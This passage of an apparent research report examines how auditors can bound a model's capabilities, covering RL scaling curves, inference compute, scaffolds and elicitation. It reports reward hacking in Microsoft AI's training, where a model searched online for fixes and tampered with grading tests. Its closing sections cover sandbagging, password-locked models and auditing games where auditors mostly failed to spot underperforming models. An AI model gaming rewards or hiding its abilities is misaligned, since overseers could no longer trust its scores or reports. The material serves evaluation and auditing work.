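Even the unit of compute can change the forecast. For the run with code, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model had scored 36.7% at step 200, so the maximum further gain was almost 12 points under the first fit and little more than 1 point under the second. The two units differ because the model's attempts grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100% with either unit because that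 was the highest value the procedure allowed.

These tests stop at two or three times the fitted compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks at RL more generally, tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the fitted compute and argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. A developer who claims that a forecast holds that far beyond the fitted compute should therefore have tested it on the environments it covers.

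### Published curves for Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1

Developers have published reward curves for some large commercial models, but usually without enough detail to extrapolate them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced the company's new reasoning model, reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data. Accuracy on a held-out set of tasks also rose smoothly. These results suggest that RL was still improving the model and that the gains didn't come only from memorising the training tasks.

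The post measures RL compute in steps, which is a poor unit for this model. Meta's training included a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again. The compute needed for each step probably rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. The post's text doesn't give the number of attempts per step or the total GPU-hours, so a reader can't tell how much compute extending the curve would take.

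Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a reasoning model the company trained from scratch, gives much more detail. It reports "log-linear climbs" over thousands of RL steps. Two of the curves plot single-attempt scores on AIME 2025 and on hard LiveCodeBench problems, and a third plots scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks.

The long climb in mathematics and coding combined several RL runs and more than one base model. When training collapsed or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a checkpoint on successful attempts from the earlier RL and continued from there. A plot of the score against steps therefore includes gains from new pretraining as well as from RL. The team also raised the maximum output length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which let the model use up to 16 times as many tokens per attempt. A longer output limit raised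 the ceiling in Khatri's experiments too.

Microsoft AI also provides a more detailed version of these curves, which marks the restarts, the changes of base model and the output limits. An auditor would need that version, because anyone who extends the simple curve is assuming that the developer will keep finding similar improvements. Extending it may be a sensible way to forecast the company's progress, but it doesn't show what further RL would do for one model with a fixed recipe. The mixture of changes may also help explain why the curves stayed log-linear for so long, while Khatri's runs, which kept the model and set of problems fixed, flattened.

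The curves also track specialist models, not the model Microsoft released. The team trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. They then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' output and gave it a final, shorter round of RL. The released model's score depends on how well this process combined the specialists' abilities, which none of the three curves measures.

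### Skills outside the validation set

A held-out problem can still closely resemble the training problems. Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 validation problems at random from the same collection as the training problems. That is good practice for checking a scaling law, but it tests generalisation only to similar problems. In their runs with smaller batches, the validation score kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. Extrapolating the validation curve would therefore have predicted gains that didn't appear on those benchmarks.

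The opposite error is more serious for a capability bound, since a model can improve at tasks that the curve doesn't cover. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the two models that Cheng and colleagues trained changed in different ways:

| Test | Skill | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
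| ACPBench | planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse | calling tools correctly | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Both models improved at mathematics, so their reward curves would have looked broadly similar. But planning improved by almost 12 points in Qwen and got worse in Gemma, while tool use got worse in Qwen and improved in Gemma. An auditor couldn't have worked out these changes from the mathematics scores.

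A falling score doesn't always mean the model has lost the skill. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the correct call after RL but then invented further steps and repeated the call, so it failed the test. Software that stopped the model after its first call would have avoided this failure.

### Changes in tasks and rewards

If a curve shows the average reward on training batches instead of on a fixed set of problems, it can change even when the model's ability doesn't. Suppose half of the training problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an average of 57.5%. If the developer then removes the easy problems, the average falls to 20% with no change in the weights.

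Developers often remove problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Microsoft AI has the model attempt each problem 128 times and trains only on problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. The average pass rate on these training problems therefore has to stay in that range however able the model becomes, and it could stay flat for weeks while the model moved on to much harder problems.

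The reward can also include more than correctness. Microsoft adds a bonus for reasoning in a consistent language and subtracts a penalty for length, equal to 0.25 times the problem's pass rate times the share of the output limit that the attempt uses. If a model always solves a problem and uses half the limit, the penalty is 0.125. If the team then doubles the limit and the model gives the same answers, the penalty falls to 0.0625, so the reward rises even though the model isn't solving any more problems.

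A pass rate measured on a fixed set of problems avoids both difficulties. But a fixed set eventually becomes too easy, and a pass rate close to 100% can't show further improvement.

### Reward without a solution

A model can also earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft AI used a language model to monitor attempts at software tasks, had people review the suspicious ones, and found three main types of reward hacking. In some attempts, the model searched the internet for the original fix, since the tasks came from public code repositories. In others, it looked for the fix in the repository's saved history or tampered with the tests that graded its work.

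The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. The report doesn't give the frequency of these tricks, so readers can't correct the coding curve for them. According to the report, some tampering is also hard to prevent, such as changing how the testing software behaves.

Microsoft reports numbers for a related weakness in its safety training, where a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers from 1 to 5. In an audit of attempts by the model being trained, 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy still scored 3 or more. The reward model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with compliance. A model trained on those scores alone could have broken the policy and still shown a healthy reward curve. Microsoft therefore gave every non-compliant answer the minimum reward, whatever its other scores.

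The 87.8% is how often the reward model failed to penalise bad answers, not how often the model learned to exploit it. The closest figure for software tasks comes from Arctic-SWE, which found that nearly a third of the tasks in three public training sets would accept a wrong solution. If a model correctly solves 40% of such tasks and learns to pass a third of the rest with wrong solutions, its pass rate rises to 60%, although it solves no more tasks than before.

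A score inflated by a grading loophole can mislead even an auditor who wants only an upper limit on the model's coding ability. Finding the loophole is a separate skill that matters for security, but the reward curve counts it as success at coding. If the developer closes the loophole, the pass rate drops, and any law fitted to the earlier readings no longer applies.

### Abilities that no environment tests

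Some abilities never appear in a reward curve because no training environment tests them. Microsoft AI found that adding science and mathematics problems to its software training improved the model's results on software engineering and tool use. This shows that practice in one area can raise ability in another, and the second area can be one the developer isn't measuring.

The jump in SWE-2.1's cybersecurity score, which Cognition links to training for general intelligence and long tasks, may be an example. Even an accurate extrapolation of the reward curve for ordinary coding tasks would not have predicted that score. An auditor would have had to run a security test on the saved checkpoints to see the increase during training.

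## How much further do inference compute, tools and scaffolds take the same weights?

Longer reasoning, more attempts and a better scaffold can all improve a model's performance without changing its weights. None of these gains appears in a training record, because whoever runs the model chooses these settings after training ends. That may be a customer or, if the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware.

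### One model, many scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested 12 models on up to seven benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. For each model and benchmark, they plotted a curve S(t), the share of attempts in which the model had submitted a correct answer by the time it had used t tokens. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the weights can do.

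The clearest results come from cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the post's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

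In a separate test, AISI had models attack two simulated networks, a task that requires many sequential steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of it levelling off.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

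The horizon moves this much because longer tasks need more tokens. By AISI's figures, an agent uses thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A small token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. One of the simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

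The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Across models released over the previous year, AISI found that cyber time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An auditor who tested each new model with the same small budget would underestimate both its ability and its improvement over the previous model.

### Longer attempts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it needs more tokens to do more work on a problem. It can use the extra tokens to write out intermediate steps, try another method or check a result. With tools, it can also run a program, read the error message and fix the program. Each step depends on the ones before, so one long attempt can succeed where several short ones fail.

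A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, far below their token budgets of 5 million or more. They therefore used compaction, in which the software replaced the earlier part of an attempt's record with the model's own summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. In half of the attempts on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the software told the model whether each answer was correct.

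The table shows how much six models gained on average on those five benchmarks when they had more than the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
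| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only slightly, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget less than doubled. That does not explain HealthBench, where 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model cannot check its answer to a medical question in this way.

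The averages hide large differences between models. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and present their results as a conservative lower bound on what inference compute can achieve.

### Repeated attempts

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at a task can go differently from the first. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500 (1 - 0.99^500). If the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the model needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is about 300 attempts when p is 1% and 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

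*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that, with fixed weights, the share of problems a model solved at least once kept growing as the number of sampled answers per problem rose into the thousands. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that generating several candidate answers and selecting among them can be a better use of compute than running a larger model.

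A rare success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. An attacker who tries 500 exploits can see which one opens the system, but a patient given 500 diagnoses, five of them correct, is no better off without a way to tell which five are right.

A checker that makes mistakes can also erase much of the gain. Suppose a model makes 500 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, giving about 5 correct answers and 495 wrong ones. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 15 answers, of which 5 are correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

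Published curves depend partly on how success is counted. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

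They also compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with spending them on ten attempts a tenth as long. With ten, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only 3 points. The two benchmarks with the largest gains are also the ones where a user would find it hardest to pick out the best of ten answers.

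Splitting the tokens across several attempts helps only if each attempt still has enough to finish. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts overtook one long one only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of the six solved fewer FrontierMath problems that way. The better choice varies with the task and the model, so an auditor who wants the highest score has to try both.

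### Unsolved mathematics at fixed and larger budgets

Mathematical proofs suit repeated attempts because software can check them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checks every step, so a false success is very unlikely.

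Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

An accounting problem shows how much even this score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software charged it at the lower prices of an older model (*FrontierMath Erdős*). Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. The two solutions counted in the official score cost $218 and $247, and Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third that cost $405. The same run would therefore have scored zero with a $200 limit, two with a $300 limit and three with the amount Astra actually had. These scores are approximate, because Astra could see how much of its budget seemed to be left and may have paced its work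 accordingly.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

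The original run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Spending about 11 times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Budgets, scaffolds and numbers of attempts all varied, so it's unclear which change helped most. But the same weights could solve problems that they failed to solve in a single $300 attempt.

### Scaffolds, memory and tools

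On its own, a language model only produces text. A scaffold turns that text into actions. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and may pass parts of the job to other copies of the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players. In September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, on the same set of non-public games.

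The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The only working memory it carries forward is the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations instead of leaving the model to rely on its notes.

The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting. A fair comparison uses the same setting for both harnesses:

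| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At the maximum setting, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. The higher score didn't require more inference compute. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

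OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark, using tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under unfamiliar conditions.

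OpenAI has an interest in showing its own models at their best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies. Someone setting a capability bound needs the higher score, because a claim that Astra could do no better than 63% on these games would have been more than 35 points too low.

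Tools can add abilities that the model would otherwise have to imitate in text. In another ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could run its own code in a sandbox. It wrote separate programs for different games, including one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted guards' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

More elaborate scaffolds combine many attempts, and sometimes several models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier benchmark, in which the solver has to infer the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The system generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some by reasoning about the grid as text and others by looking at an image of it or writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates' reasoning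 and rank the two best answers, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

Land's system scored 72.9% on non-public puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90. The scaffold added 20 points for about 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't fully isolate one set of weights, because 8 of the system's 29 candidates come from Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But the gain required no new model training, and no one could have predicted it from the three developers' training records.

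The system's results on public puzzles show why recognising success matters. At least one candidate was right for 144 of 167 test grids, but the judges missed the right answer on 17 of those 144. A majority vote would have missed seven more. On one puzzle, the judges chose the only correct candidate over 20 that gave one of two wrong answers. On another, every candidate was wrong, but a judge combined parts of several into a correct answer.

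Elaborate scaffolds don't always help, so an auditor can't assume that the most complicated one gives the highest result. For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the model a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and software that let it delegate work to subagents and keep a permanent memory. In earlier tests on other open conjectures, neither the library nor the software had improved on a basic agent with minimal tools. Land also found that repeatedly asking models to refine their answers made the answers more alike and lowered the score.

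### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing these very different methods, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

Suppose a benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A method that adds Δ points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

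10^(Δ/b)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points and a scaffold adds 7, the scaffold is worth as much as training with 10^0.7, or about five, times the compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they surveyed, including prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

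Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods allow the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The estimate covers RL and longer reasoning together, so it doesn't isolate the gain from fixed weights.

The unit helps compare methods on one benchmark, but it depends heavily on b. If the score rose by only 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the same 7-point scaffold would equal a 25-fold increase in compute. If b were 10 on ARC-AGI-3, the 36-point effect of the harness would equal an increase of almost 4,000-fold. That number would not reliably predict how the harness would affect other tasks, because the effect came largely from removing a handicap in memory. An auditor would also have trouble estimating b, because it comes from a series of models trained with the same recipe, and few developers have published one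 for current models.

### How much of the RL gain is really longer reasoning?

The effects of RL and inference compute are hard to separate because RL teaches models to reason at greater length. Ord argues that most of the gain in recent reasoning models has come from this extra length. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason before it answers, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed it was built from. He estimated what the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one, then attributed the improvement up to that score to RL and the rest to longer reasoning.

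| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The split depends on the choice of starting model, which Anthropic has not confirmed, and on a straight line drawn through a few scores. The split also doesn't mean that the older model could have made the same gains by writing more. Ord thinks RL makes long reasoning productive, so the gains require both RL and long reasoning. If he is right, an auditor who limits a model's reasoning to the length its base model used would miss most of what RL had added.

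Ord concludes that progress will become more expensive, because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. He estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI explains that this estimate comes from two charts OpenAI published with its o1 model. On AIME problems, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take two successive 100-fold increases in RL compute.

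Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes solve. But it notes that the charts have no numbers on their compute axes, and that a better RL recipe can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a GRPO baseline, though these runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

It also argues that the cost will fall. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

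Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this fall may reflect smaller models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. Most of the fall comes from new models, not from cheaper use of old ones. Epoch AI's reply is therefore stronger on whether a capability will become affordable than on what one fixed set of weights can do. The two sides largely agree that longer reasoning adds a great deal to what the same weights can do.

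### What limits the gains

Cost is the most obvious limit. When success rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, each further gain of the same size costs more than all the previous ones together. AISI measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, one succeeds when each attempt spends $2, 10 succeed at $10 each, and 15 succeed at $40 each. The cost per success falls from $200 to $100, then rises to $267. AISI and Irregular found that it also fell and then rose on their difficult tasks. It rises because, beyond some point, most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

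But the amounts can be small for an attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Prices have also fallen fast, so an auditor who argues that a harmful use would be too expensive has to say how long that will remain true.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score curve as levelled off if, at its final slope, ten times as many tokens would add less than one point. By this measure, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. All six were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

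On one of the simulated networks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 had become stuck early, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the 32 steps. AISI had reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

A flat curve can also result from how the test is run. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed it to try a new approach might have got further. On ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's reasoning setting from high to maximum with the Standard harness added 8 points, while changing the harness at the high setting added 45. An auditor who saw only the first result could have concluded that Astra was close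 to its limit.

Finally, a model may be unable to solve some tasks at any budget. Repeated failures don't show whether a task is impossible for the model or just very rarely solved, and expensive tests allow few attempts. Epoch AI's further work on the Erdős problems included 172 completed attempts on 56 problems that Astra never solved. If all 56 had the same chance of success per attempt, 172 failures would put that chance below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But each problem had only two to five attempts, and three failures on one problem are compatible with a chance as high as 63%. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 once in three attempts each. If its chance on each attempt was one in three, it would fail all three about 30% of the time, so either problem could easily have ended up among the unsolved ones.

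Others have since solved some of the problems that Astra did not. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least 12 of the problems Astra failed to solve were therefore solvable, but this doesn't show that its weights could have solved them with a larger budget.

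## How can an auditor tell whether tests have drawn out what a model can do?

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, as long as the successes are genuine. A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks might have solved 60% with a better prompt, better tools or more tokens. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score they would have obtained with better elicitation. In this example, the gap is 20 percentage points.

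Nobody can directly measure how far a model's test score falls below the best score it could get, because that best score is unknown. An auditor can only check how thoroughly the testers worked and whether their methods bring out hidden abilities in models already known to have them.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French-English dictionary for a translation test, doesn't count. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found. The definition also leaves out abilities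 that appear only after fine-tuning, but a capability bound for a model with public weights has to cover them.

### Why scores fall short

| Cause | What the record of an attempt may show | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt or missing tools | the model does long calculations by hand or never checks its work | improve the prompt and the scaffold |
| Small budget | attempts stop at the token or time limit | raise the limit |
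| Refusal | the model declines the task | test a version without refusals |
| Formatting failure | a correct answer in the wrong form, or a failed tool call | repair the software and repeat the attempt |
| Underperformance | possibly nothing unusual | fine-tune the model on good answers |

A tester can find most of these problems by reading the attempts. Underperformance, when a model does less than it can, is harder to find because its attempts may look like a weaker model's. When a model conceals its ability in a test, researchers call this sandbagging. The cause could be a developer who wants the model to look weaker, a flawed attempt to remove a dangerous ability, or the model's own reasoning about the test. Some underperformance is unrelated to testing. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced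 themselves as uneducated.

### A careful elicitation procedure

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines on elicitation alongside an example protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous AI. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute uses across its work. These documents and more recent practice suggest a procedure that an auditor can check step by step.

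Testers begin with a baseline score and a small pilot study, then try to raise the score with better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They should do this tuning on tasks that are not in the final test. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% and the testers try 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks. If the results varied independently, the best prompt would score about 53% by luck alone. Someone looking for an upper limit may not mind an inflated score, but this luck makes it impossible to tell which changes helped. AISI's researchers also report the changes that didn't help, so readers can see how much they tried.

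The next step is to remove spurious failures, which come from an easily fixable problem and not from a lack of ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 20 of the failures come from badly formatted answers or crashed tools. Leaving those out gives a score of 50% (40 of 80). If the testers also leave out 20 attempts in which the model was really stuck, the score rises to 67% (40 of 60). METR recommends correcting spurious failures during the test, and warns that the result will be too high if testers treat real failures as spurious, or too low if the model has a fixable weakness that never shows up as a specific failure. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could complete this level of elicitation within a month, though reading and correcting the attempts takes a lot of work.

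Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A released model may refuse to write an exploit even if it is able to, so its score reflects its safeguards as well as its ability. Usually only the developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions.

After fixing these problems, testers raise the budget until the score levels off, and check that a turn limit or timeout didn't cause the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues recommend also reporting scores at small budgets, because they show what people with few resources could do. AISI similarly considers how much skill, expertise and computing power different attackers would have. How much elicitation a test needs therefore depends on which users the capability bound is meant to cover.

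The last step is to add a margin for improvements the testers didn't find. METR measured how much its own elicitation raised scores on a separate set of tasks, so that it could roughly estimate performance after more work. Suppose a model scores 40% in the final test, and a further month of work on similar models added up to 12 points. The auditor should allow for a score of 52%. If the level of concern is 50%, the test doesn't show that the model's capability is below that level.

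Such a margin is an estimate, and METR says its own may be too large because the tasks particularly suited the best agents of the GPT-4 era. But it also thinks people with access to the weights could probably improve an agent considerably more than its own team did.

### Experiments with a known answer

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers train models to hide an ability and then try to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover:

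recovery = (score after elicitation - locked score) / (score with the password - locked score)

If a model scores 30% when locked and 80% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 70% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on some subjects often unlocked others locked with different passwords.

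*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models of this kind. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried steering, without success. Steering adds a fixed change to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

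Le and colleagues then got a related method to work. They find a direction v along which the activations differ between honest and locked behaviour, and set the activation h to its honest value t along that direction:

h → h - (h·v)v + tv

In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way from locked to honest, then rose sharply, which helps explain why smaller changes had failed. On eleven locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It recovered nothing from models with more complicated locks. It also needs a few examples of the same model answering honestly, which an auditor may not have.

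In all these experiments, the researchers knew from the start that the models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

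In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read attempts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and wrote that they were confident that only one model should be deployed, but it was one of the two underperforming models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly.

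| Method | Study | Recovery of hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Taylor and colleagues | unreliable; one underperforming model gained less than some harmless ones |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the same kind of task | Taylor and colleagues | full, for both underperforming models |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Taylor and colleagues | large for the model that underperformed broadly, almost none for the other |
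| Training the model not to refuse | Taylor and colleagues | none |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations | Greenblatt and colleagues | nearly full, except for explaining errors in code |
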